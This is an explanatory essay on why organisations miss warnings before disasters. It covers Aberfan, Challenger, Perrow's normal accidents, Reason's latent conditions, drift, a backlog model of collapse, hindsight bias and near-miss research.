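The failure to follow regulations was also more deliberate than at Hixon. The authorities had waived a by-law on the fire resistance of outer walls so that the architects could use acrylic. Officials must have recognised that the material did not meet the rule, so Turner's class of unnoticed violations covers this case only in part. They did, however, fail to notice how much the rest of the building's safety depended on that rule.

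### Agreeing on what to neglect

Turner thought that some inattention was necessary in organisations. In a remark that Weick later singled out, he suggested that they achieve a minimum of coordination by persuading decision-makers to "agree that they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration". Nobody can consider everything, and if each manager in a coal company worried about different things, they could hardly agree on where to dig. Training, job descriptions and standard forms help to settle which questions everyone will leave out.

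The Coal Board's neglect of its tips was of this kind. The tribunal observed that most mining work is underground and that the industry's best men work there, so miners paid no more attention to rubbish tips than householders pay to dustbins. The Board made mechanical engineers responsible for the tips, and they had only a layman's understanding of what makes a heap of waste stable. Its civil engineers would have understood the danger if they had looked, but the tips were not their job. McLean adds that the area's civil and mechanical engineers were feuding.

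When people in an organisation share the same neglect, a colleague who checks a decision will usually leave out the same considerations as the person who made it, so the check isn't really a second opinion. According to Howd, Turner wrote that organisations which coordinate in this way are "building-in catastrophic potential". Shared neglect also explains why outside complaints can be so valuable and so easy to dismiss. The complainants noticed the tip because they had never agreed to neglect it, but for the same reason they seemed to the staff not to understand mining.

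Turner's remark is an incomplete guide to prevention, though. Every organisation neglects countless things, nearly all of them harmless, and the remark does not help a manager identify the dangerous ones. After Aberfan, the tribunal addressed one dangerous omission by recommending that mine owners regard every tip as potentially dangerous and treat it as an engineering structure. The Coal Board created a civil engineer's post in each area, which made someone responsible for thinking about the ground. Inspections ordered immediately after the disaster had already found several other tips that might be unstable, so the neglect was not confined to one colliery.

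### Who gets to define a hazard

Some people have more say than others in what an organisation neglects. Turner remarked that powerful groups specify the hazards and the precautions. He was discussing disagreement, and noted that people who see the situation differently may confront those who present the official definition. He concluded that differences in power affect what people know about accidents and what they expect.

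At Aberfan the council could write to the Coal Board about the tip, but the Board decided whether it was dangerous. The tribunal did not blame the council for giving way, because the council had assumed that the Board was acting on sound technical advice. The Board's reputation for expertise was enough to make other people doubt their own judgement, so it did not need to silence anybody. Many of the village's men worked at the colliery, which may also have made it harder to press a complaint.

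The Board kept trying to define the hazard after the disaster. For weeks it maintained that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the geological conditions. One of its witnesses finally conceded on the 65th day that the tip's instability had been foreseeable. The parties disputed whether Tip 7 had slid in 1963 until the next day, when the Board's own expert accepted the evidence of an aerial photograph. Villagers had seen the result three years earlier, but their observations had carried less weight.

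The government's proposals of October 1967 addressed this imbalance as well as the engineering. They would let a local authority that was worried about a working tip ask the Ministry of Power to investigate. If the authority was still not satisfied, it could take the matter to an independent arbiter, who could order the owner to do further work. This is a better remedy than asking powerful organisations to listen more carefully, because the council would no longer have to persuade the Board that its fears were justified.

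### Choo's three groups

Choo, who drew on Turner and later accident research, sorted the reasons for missed warnings into three groups. An epistemic blind spot occurs when a warning does not fit people's beliefs, or when they have no frame of reference for recognising it as a warning. In risk denial, people register the warning, often in a formal report, but discount it because of their values and priorities. With a structural impediment, people recognise the warning, but the organisation's rules, roles and divisions prevent an effective response.

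Choo gives the period before the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of a blind spot. That July, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to colleagues that Bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools. Other agencies had reports about the use of aircraft as weapons. But officials generally expected an attack overseas and interpreted the reports accordingly. The reports were also spread over several offices, so this was partly a case of variable disjunction too.

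Choo illustrates risk denial with the 1995 collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank. An internal audit in mid-1994 found that Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, ran both the trading and the back office that kept its records, and recommended separating the two roles. Several of the bank's most senior executives saw the report, but by the following February nobody had acted on it, and Leeson's losses from unauthorised trading had reached about a billion dollars. His managers regarded him as a star, and the bank valued speed over controls.

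The painkiller Vioxx is a less clear-cut example. In a trial that its maker, Merck, published in 2000, heart attacks and strokes were four times as common among people taking Vioxx as among those taking another drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not rule this out, because it compared the two drugs only with each other. The stronger evidence of denial is that, by Choo's account, Merck did not respond to a call for further studies and dismissed later findings as flawed. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after patients taking the drug in another trial were twice as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as those taking a placebo.

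Choo illustrates structural impediment with the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in February 2003 because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers and managers asked three times for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. The mission's managers cancelled all three requests, partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels. But they also did not believe that foam could seriously damage a shuttle, which is a blind spot, and they worried about delays to the schedule, which looks more like denial.

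A case at Children's Hospital Boston, also from 2003, fits the category better. A five-year-old boy had a prolonged seizure after surgery, and the specialist on the telephone ordered less medication than the standard protocol required. A resident was alarmed by the dose but did not intervene, and another doctor thought the decision was the specialist's to make. The boy had stopped breathing by the time a senior physician arrived. Everyone at the bedside knew he was in danger, but none of them felt personally in charge of his care.

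Choo goes beyond Turner with this last group. Turner had already described rigid beliefs, which correspond to Choo's blind spots, and a reluctance to fear the worst, which corresponds to much of risk denial. But he restricted the incubation network to events that people did not perceive or misperceived. The doctors in Boston understood the warning and still did not act effectively on it, so by his criterion their failure would fall outside the network. Choo's grouping covers more of what goes wrong in organisations, but it no longer offers a single explanation.

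Choo recommends alternative ways of looking at a problem for blind spots, an open climate for discussion where people deny risks, and deliberate overlap of information between units for structural impediments. With this overlap, each unit routinely sees some material beyond its immediate needs. At Hixon, this might have shown the same person both the speed of the transporter and the warning time. It would also have given that person much more to read, most of it irrelevant, and Turner gives a mass of irrelevant material as one reason why people miss warnings.

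## How did later accident researchers explain the same build-up?

Turner explained the build-up to a disaster by what people missed or misread. Later researchers who studied similar accidents looked for the cause in the design of the technology, decisions by senior managers, slowly loosening standards, daily pressure to save money and effort, or the sheer number of small problems. Some of their explanations fit within Turner's, but Perrow's does not, and neither does a 2002 mathematical model in which an organisation collapses even though its people know how to deal with every problem.

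### Complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow traced some accidents to two properties of a technology. Interactive complexity means its parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot follow at the time. Tight coupling means one failure leads to the next so fast that nobody can step in before serious damage occurs. When a complex system is loosely coupled, small failures may combine in baffling ways, but the staff have time to work out what is happening. Trouble spreads quickly through a simple, tightly coupled system, but engineers can foresee its route and block it. Perrow thought a system with both complexity and tight coupling would sooner or later have an accident however well people ran it, and he called this a normal accident, or system accident.

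In a passage that *Barry Turner* reprints, Perrow wrote that most accidents in risky systems come from a single major failure that somebody could have prevented, while a substantial minority come from small failures that interact unexpectedly.

That minority may have no incubation period. Two minor faults can appear within the same hour, and if they have never coincided before, there is no earlier warning for anyone to misread, so better communication would not help much. Extra safety devices may make things worse, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow therefore thought that societies might have to radically redesign some technologies or give them up.

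Pidgeon replied in the second edition of Turner's book that Perrow's account "appears overly deterministic", because Perrow had derived it mainly from the structure of the technology. If that structure determines whether accidents happen, then the beliefs of people in the plant and how they change over the years, which were Turner's subject, matter little. Pidgeon also found complexity and coupling hard to use in practice and doubted that they were independent of each other.

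Accident rates also fit Perrow's classification poorly. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and mining and most manufacturing as less so. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash, while mines, refineries and chemical plants have poor safety records. They add that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred the coupling of some systems from a rough idea of how often they failed, and to the extent that he did, his classification cannot explain those failures.

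Perrow later wrote that the vast majority of disasters have organisational and ultimately sociocultural causes, and that only a few are system accidents. This view is much closer to Turner's than the one in his 1984 book. Perrow's theory still usefully limits Turner's, because an investigator who assumes that every accident had a long incubation period will probably find one, even where the cause was mostly coincidence.

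### Latent conditions

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, James Reason (1990) also described a long build-up, but he explained it by separating active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors and violations with immediate effects, usually by people at the controls. Latent failures, which he later called latent conditions, are decisions whose harmful effects lie dormant until some local event triggers them. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, leaving them open was an active failure. The latent failures already existed. The crew was too small and overworked, managers were pressing it to keep to a strict timetable, and the dock was unsuitable for the ship.

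Reason compared latent failures to pathogens that live in the body and cause disease only when combined with another factor, such as stress. He supported this with figures from the American nuclear industry, which had identified 387 root causes behind 180 significant events in 1983 and 1984. By his reading, at least 92 per cent of the causes were man-made, but only about 8 per cent began with operators. Most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by managers and designers.

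Reason also explained where incubating faults come from. He thought that people high in an organisation have the most opportunity to create them, because they divide money, staff and time between production and safety. Spending on production has fairly certain results that managers see quickly. Successful spending on safety mostly results in few or no accidents, which is also what managers see when they have spent too little and been lucky. When bad news arrives, managers can blame careless operators and point to all the safety equipment they have installed.

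Unlike Turner's incubation network, latent conditions include faults that people know about, such as a crew shortage that a ferry's owners are aware of. Reason saw no conflict between the two ideas and wrote that Turner's attention to culture enriched his own idea.

Reason admitted that the metaphor was "far from being a workable theory". Every organisation has tired staff and out-of-date manuals, and the idea would be little use if investigators could identify the dangerous ones only after an accident. He wanted general indicators of an organisation's health, comparable to blood pressure, that would predict accidents in many industries. He cited one encouraging result from a comparison of safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise similar. An effective safety information system distinguished the two groups better than anything except top managers' concern for safety.

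### The O-rings of *Challenger*

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that the seals had failed in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* devotes a chapter to the joint's history, which consists mostly of warnings that engineers had seen, measured and written down.

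Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments, with the second ring as a backup for the first. Putty was meant to keep heat away from the rings. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to reach them, so by the original standard any burn mark meant that something had gone wrong.

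In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint would open slightly at ignition, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement mattered. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters signed a waiver the following March. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

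Meanwhile the shuttle kept flying, and engineers kept finding damage when they took the recovered boosters apart:

| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left it out of the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted it, because they calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
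| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed two primary rings in the joints between segments, and heat had reached a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was eroded too | Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight |
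| October 1985 | More erosion and soot | Did not mention it at the top-level review for the next flight |

One safety measure probably made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad seal, so Thiokol and NASA raised the pressure. The higher pressure also made holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with damage to the nozzle joints rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent after one increase in pressure and to 88 per cent after the next. Both organisations knew about the holes but considered a reliable check more important.

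Some engineers became alarmed during 1985. Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint did at ignition. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal, but at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a failure in one of the joints between segments could kill a crew. The company set up a task force, but one of its members complained in October that colleagues were delaying its work "by every possible means". In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system. When the chairman asked why anyone would close a problem before solving it, the engineer who had drafted the request said he had been asked to do it.

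### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous flight. According to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Somebody pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the 53°F flight had left far more soot, but he could not quantify his concern.

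Thiokol's people then left the call to talk among themselves. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour, the company reversed its advice. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried and failed to prove that the motor would not work. He had not noticed the change at the time.

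The managers had looked only at flights with damaged rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. Better evidence was available from the undamaged flights. When the Rogers Commission included them, it found heat damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F at launch.

### How damage became normal

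Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains the launches by the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm because nothing bad has followed. She argues that the warnings looked much weaker at the time than they did afterwards. Some were mixed, because the flight after a damaged one often had less damage or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. For instance, Thiokol attributed the soot of January 1985 partly to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the damage became routine, and engineers took its regularity as a sign that the joint was performing as predicted. The shuttle was also an experimental craft on which many parts had problems on every mission, so one more anomaly did not stand out.

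The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called NASA's decisions "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard for the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison. In a passage reprinted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that the engineers' analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had convinced them that it was safe to fly. A person playing Russian roulette, by contrast, knows there is a bullet in the gun. But Feynman was right that the reasoning was flawed. The ring that lost 0.171 inches had far exceeded the calculated maximum loss, which should have cast doubt on the calculation for the other joints. Mulloy, the booster project manager, instead concluded that this particular ring could never have sealed and that a stronger leak check would prevent a repeat.

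The case belongs in Turner's incubation period, because people misread what they saw. But in Turner's account conditions change while beliefs stay nearly the same, whereas at NASA the change was mainly in how much damage to the joint people considered acceptable. The joint itself had been faulty from the start. An organisation can therefore keep careful records, discuss every anomaly and still incubate a disaster, because each discussion may change what people consider acceptable.

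### Structural secrecy

NASA had a review system meant to catch such mistakes. Before each launch, engineering judgements went through four levels of review, from the contractor to headquarters. Vaughan argues that this system failed because of structural secrecy. She means that an organisation's structure, and its members' dependence on one another for information, hide the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. Top officials could not repeat the engineering analysis, so they relied on the project group that had already judged the damage acceptable.

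For example, Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the January 1985 soot, written for Marshall, named cold as a factor. By the time it reached the top-level review, it was a single chart that described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. NASA's safety staff were little help, because they depended on the agency for money and could not run independent tests. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

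Structural secrecy differs from Turner's variable disjunction of information, in which several parties hold different facts. Here the overseers may receive the right facts, but together with somebody else's conclusion about them. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the entire history of the erosion and told it that flying was safe.

Vaughan goes too far, however, when she writes that everyone at the agency knew about the problem. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint a secret seal "which no one that we know knew about". The managers directly above Mulloy's centre did not know that he had waived the launch constraint six times. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, testified that he had personally decided not to report Thiokol's concerns to a higher level the evening before the launch. Vaughan's structural explanation accounts for the preceding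 years better than it accounts for his decision.

The strongest support for Vaughan's explanation is that the same thing happened again with *Columbia*. Engineers had seen foam strike the shuttle on many flights before a strike fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003, and they too had come to regard it as tolerable. After *Challenger*, NASA had replaced managers, changed its rules and created a new safety office. But the office lacked the authority over other safety staff that the commission had asked for, and local safety offices were still funded by the programmes they oversaw. Outside pressure on budgets and schedules also continued. Vaughan calls its effect inside NASA a culture of production, in which the agency would stop flights for an obvious danger but not an ambiguous one.

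### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen made this kind of pressure the centre of his explanation. In a 1997 article he described organisations as working within three limits, set by financial loss, staff workload and safety. Managers push away from the financial limit and workers push away from the workload limit, so the organisation tends to move towards the safety limit, beyond which it has accidents. Dekker developed a similar idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011), in which a long series of small steps, each sensible at the time, leads to an accident.

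At the flour mills, drift would mean that a manager stretches the cleaning interval from fourteen days to sixteen to save overtime. Nothing happens, so the next manager tries eighteen. Both see the cost of cleaning every month but not the benefit, which is the imbalance Reason had described. That is enough to cause drift, even if neither manager misses a warning or holds an absurd belief about dust.

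Drift therefore helps explain why so many changes during incubation are harmful, whereas Turner mainly explained why such changes go unnoticed. Dekker treats drift as a related idea rather than a rival theory. In a passage that *Barry Turner* reprints, he lists it with the normalisation of deviance among ideas that all refer in some way to disaster incubation.

Marcus and Nichols studied two nuclear power plants over several years and concluded, in *On the Edge*, that the distribution of attention, knowledge and resources affected whether staff recognised potential problems. They argue that an organisation can drift towards disaster unless it keeps enough resources to learn from unusual events. But when a plant is under financial pressure, its managers are likely to see spare staff as an obvious way to save money.

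### When ordinary interruptions pile up

In all these explanations except drift, something people did not understand plays a large part. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, asked whether enough familiar problems could cause a disaster without any new or puzzling ones.

They started with the collision of two Boeing 747s on Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. A bomb had closed the airport where both aircraft were due to land. The KLM crew had to cope with a strict limit on their working hours, a runway area too narrow for easy manoeuvring, garbled messages from the tower and drifting cloud. None of these problems was very unusual. As the problems accumulated, the crew communicated less clearly and took in less of what was happening. The captain eventually began his take-off without clearance while the other aircraft was on the runway ahead, hidden by the cloud.

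In the model, an interruption is an unexpected event that stops people from finishing what they are doing. They know how to deal with it, but doing so takes time and thought. Unresolved interruptions form a backlog, which grows when interruptions arrive faster than people resolve them. If somebody handles an interruption wrongly, it stays in the backlog.

Stress depends on how fast people would have to work to clear the backlog in the time they want, compared with their normal speed. If a crew normally resolves ten interruptions a minute and has twenty to clear in the next minute, it needs to work at twice its normal rate. Performance rises with stress up to a peak and then falls, in an inverted U. Before the peak, a larger backlog makes people work faster, so it shrinks. Beyond the peak, people lose track of tasks, fixate on the wrong problem and make more mistakes, so a larger backlog slows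 them down and grows further.

Rudolph and Repenning simulated an organisation in which the rate of interruptions rose for a single minute. The organisation recovered when the rate doubled. When the rate rose by 120 per cent, the organisation seemed to cope for several minutes and then collapsed, although the rate had long since returned to normal.

#### A worked illustration

The reason for the sudden change is easier to see with invented numbers, which are not Rudolph and Repenning's. Suppose a safety office receives 4.2 reports a day. With a backlog of B reports, it resolves B(10 − B)/5 of them a day. This rate peaks at 5 a day when the backlog is 5 and falls to zero at a backlog of 10, where it stays. The backlog holds steady when the office resolves exactly 4.2 reports a day, which happens at two points:

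- 3 × (10 − 3)/5 = 4.2
- 7 × (10 − 7)/5 = 4.2

The backlog of 3 is stable. If three extra reports arrive together, the backlog rises to 6 and the office resolves 4.8 a day. That is more than the 4.2 coming in, so the backlog falls back towards 3.

The backlog of 7 is a tipping point. If five extra reports arrive instead of three, the backlog rises to 8 and the office resolves only 3.2 a day. The backlog then grows, at first by one report a day and then faster. About a day later it reaches 10 and the office resolves nothing. Any single surge of more than 4 reports has this effect.

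The size of surge that the office can survive depends on how busy it already is:

| Reports arriving per day | Stable backlog | Tipping point | Largest surge before tipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4.8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5.0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An increase from 4.2 to 4.8 reports a day, about 14 per cent, halves the surge the office can absorb. On an ordinary day, the staff would notice only one more report in the tray.

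#### What quantity adds to misunderstanding

For Turner, a pile of trivial letters was dangerous mainly because it hid the important one, but in the model the trivial letters are dangerous in themselves. The staff could understand every letter, share all their information and still fail. They are likely to misjudge their own capacity. Until the tipping point, a little more effort always works, so they learn from experience that they can handle a little more work.

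This also changes the remedy. The usual advice for misunderstood warnings is to stop and question one's assumptions, but that takes time. Suppose the staff of the invented office stop work for half a day to rethink their methods, during which 2.1 reports arrive. They recover if their backlog rises from 3 to 5.1, but not if it rises from 6 to 8.1. Rudolph and Repenning therefore recommend questioning the rules when there is time to spare and following them strictly under pressure. Climbers on Everest do this when they set a turnaround time before leaving for the summit.

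Another remedy is to shed some of the load. One night, several aircraft with mechanical trouble were waiting to land on an aircraft carrier, and the crew sent the worst affected to an airfield on land. It ran out of fuel and the two pilots ejected, so the decision cost at least $38 million. Rudolph and Repenning think the decision may still have prevented something worse, because the remaining aircraft landed safely. In the invented office, handing two reports to somebody else when the backlog is 8 would be enough for the office to recover.

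The model has a serious limit as an account of incubation. Its authors built it from case studies and psychological research and tested it by simulation, not on records from working organisations. Psychologists also dispute how widely the inverted U applies. The model's authors acknowledge that the best support comes from tasks that people must finish within minutes or hours, and that studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to find the curve. Even the invented office works over days, and Turner's incubation periods lasted years. The model therefore explains the last hour at Tenerife more convincingly than the ten years before a landslide.

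Still, most cases probably involve both quantity and misunderstanding. The danger from the O-rings was misunderstood, but it was also one of many risks that NASA had to settle before each *Challenger* launch. The people Thiokol's task force needed had other significant work, and the request to close the O-ring problem came during a drive to clear problems that had been open for six months or more.

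Rudolph and Repenning suggest that managers could treat it as a warning sign when the backlog keeps rising while the rate of resolution first improves and then falls. In the invented office, the rate starts to fall at a backlog of 5, and the tipping point is 7. The manager would therefore get some warning if the backlog grew slowly, but none if it suddenly jumped from 3 to 8.

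## Is the incubation period real, or does it appear only in hindsight?

Turner, Reason and Vaughan mostly described build-ups that had already ended in disaster. A sceptic can therefore argue that investigators create the incubation period themselves, because they know the outcome and pick out whatever points towards it while leaving out the rest. Any large organisation has unanswered letters, neglected rules and worried employees, so an inquiry after a disaster at any of them would find plenty of apparent warnings.

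This objection is partly about judgement, because investigators may see a warning more clearly than anyone could have at the time. It is also about which cases they study, which would be a problem even if their judgement were perfect.

### Only the failures get an inquiry

In a 1994 passage that *Barry Turner* reprints, Perrow called accident investigations "left censored", because they cover systems that failed and leave out similar systems that did not. Social scientists more often call this selecting on the outcome. NASA's managers made the same mistake on a small scale before the *Challenger* launch, when they looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings.

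Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 factories have a disaster within a decade, and that all 10 had ignored complaints from their neighbours. An inquiry into each disaster would find ignored complaints every time. Whether such complaints are a useful warning depends on the other 990 factories, which nobody investigates:

| Factories that ignored complaints but had no disaster | All factories that ignored complaints | Share of these that had a disaster |
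|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 20% |
| 490 | 500 | 2% |
| 990 | 1,000 | 1% |

Ignored complaints are a serious sign of danger in the top row, but in the bottom row they don't indicate any extra risk, because every factory ignores complaints. The ten inquiry reports would be identical in all three cases. Turner could not have solved this problem by reading 840 disaster reports instead of 84.

Studying only successful organisations has the same defect in reverse. Researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which work reliably in demanding conditions. Downer explains that finding what such organisations have in common was also meant to reveal which systems were likely to fail. But a habit found on every safe carrier may be just as common on unsafe ones, so researchers need to check the failures too. The comparison Reason cited is better designed because it included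 both safe and unsafe companies.

Turner's warning against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight does not answer Perrow, because it concerns blame and not the choice of cases. Towards the end of the 1978 book, Turner made a more relevant point, that even successful strategies depend on "the munificence of the environment" and on changes of fortune. An organisation without a disaster may therefore have been lucky, or its disaster may not have happened yet. This makes a fair comparison difficult, because some of the apparently safe factories in the table could be in an incubation period, and researchers would have to follow them for years to find out.

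### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested whether people judge the past differently once they know how it turned out (Fischhoff, 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper). Students at two Israeli universities read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know about. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The others covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy.

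For each passage, Fischhoff divided the students into five groups and listed four possible outcomes. One group did not learn what had happened. The other four groups each read an extra sentence that gave a different outcome as the true one, so three of them received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

For the Gurkha war, the average estimates in groups of 20 English-speaking students were:

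| Outcome | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the passages and groups, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In proportion, it rose most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. In the Atlanta passage, for example, the least expected outcome went from 11 to 31 per cent and the most expected only from 44 to 51. This suggests that hindsight may especially distort disaster inquiries, because disasters nearly always seem unlikely beforehand. However, even the least likely outcome in the experiment had an average estimate of about 6 per cent, which is far above the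 chance of most disasters.

The students also rated the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. In the Hebrew-speaking groups, the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 4.28 among students who did not know the outcome, 5.78 among those who thought the British had won, and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had. The supposed outcome affected which facts the students considered important, and the sceptic accuses investigators of something close to this.

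In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who had not been told. A third experiment, with 94 students, is the closest to what an inquiry panel does when it decides what a manager ought to have foreseen. Students guessed how other people who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

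Memory is unreliable in the same way. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A witness who tells an inquiry "I always thought that tip would go" may be sincere but wrong.

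Later attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one as successful and two as failures. The successful one, published in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call medium-sized. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, are a reason not to rely on the exact size of Fischhoff's effect. But hindsight bias very probably exists, because five decades of research have found it in many settings. Simply warning people about it does little to reduce it.

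Some of the change in judgement may be justified. Fischhoff accepted that people can learn from an outcome. The explosion at the flour mill, for instance, was good evidence that fourteen days was too long between cleanings. But it could not make the danger any clearer to people who worked there the month before.

Hindsight bias therefore weakens some of Turner's evidence much more than the rest. It can make a faint warning look strong, but it doesn't change when the warning was written. The council at Merthyr Tydfil wrote about the danger to the schools three years before the Aberfan disaster. Documents like this are the best evidence for an incubation period, and an investigator's opinion that a warning was obvious is much weaker evidence. But investigators choose which documents to print, whereas Fischhoff gave all his students the same facts, so the distortion in a real inquiry may be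 larger than in his experiments.

Fischhoff also thought that hindsight makes it harder to learn from the past. People who underestimate how surprising an event was have little reason to change the beliefs that failed to predict it. A manager who reads an inquiry report and thinks the disaster was easy to foresee may conclude that he would have seen it coming, and change nothing at his own factory.

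### How people treat a lucky escape

An experiment can avoid both difficulties, because the researcher decides who gets a warning and records what they do next. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley did this with near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss, in which failure was averted partly by chance. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but gave a significantly different rating after a failure. Dillon and Tinsley regard this as a lost opportunity to learn, because nobody held the manager to account for decisions that had nearly ended badly.

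Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether a lucky escape, or near miss, changes what people do. Participants ran daily operations in a computer task and received information about possible damage to a vehicle's wheels. In one experiment, everyone received the same data on failures, but only some also received a paragraph about near misses, as the screens in the paper's supplement show. Across these studies, people with the near-miss information were more inclined to choose the riskier option.

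This might be sensible, since a safe outcome is some evidence of safety, but it should usually count for little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a driver thinks the chance of wheel failure on each trip is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent, which makes the overall risk 20 per cent. A safe trip is more likely if the lower figure is right, so afterwards the driver should give that figure a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 per cent. The overall risk falls only to about 19 per cent. If the driver also learns that a wheel cracked on the trip and held by luck, the estimate should probably go up.

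Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and found that it did not fit well. People with near-miss information felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. An organisation could become bolder in the same way, even if its risk register never changed.

In a later paper, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people underestimate later danger and take more risks when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened can have the opposite effect. A safety manager therefore has some influence over the lesson people draw, for example by reporting "the second barrier was all that stopped an explosion" instead of "the second barrier worked".

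The same researchers found a similar pattern with storms. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that hearing about earlier lucky escapes can make people feel too safe to take precautions. Experience may not cure the problem, since Dolan (2019) reports in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* on research in which outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, appeared to affect the lessons pilots drew from close calls.

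The evidence from real evacuations is less clear. The hurricane experiments used hypothetical scenarios, and people may behave differently when a storm is approaching their own house. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and hit North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran threatened the region soon afterwards. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for signs that the first alarm had made people ignore the second and, according to Dillon in *Close encounters*, found none. Their finding suggests that a near miss will not always make people complacent. It doesn't refute the experiments, because a false alarm may reduce trust in forecasters without making anyone feel safe from hurricanes.

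The experiments support only part of Turner's explanation. They show that people can know about a warning and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. This fits his idea of misread events, but it fits Vaughan's normalisation of deviance even better. Each participant had all the information on one screen, so the experiments do not test what happens when six organisations each hold one piece of it. They were also short and involved individuals, whereas a landslide can take years to develop and involve several institutions.

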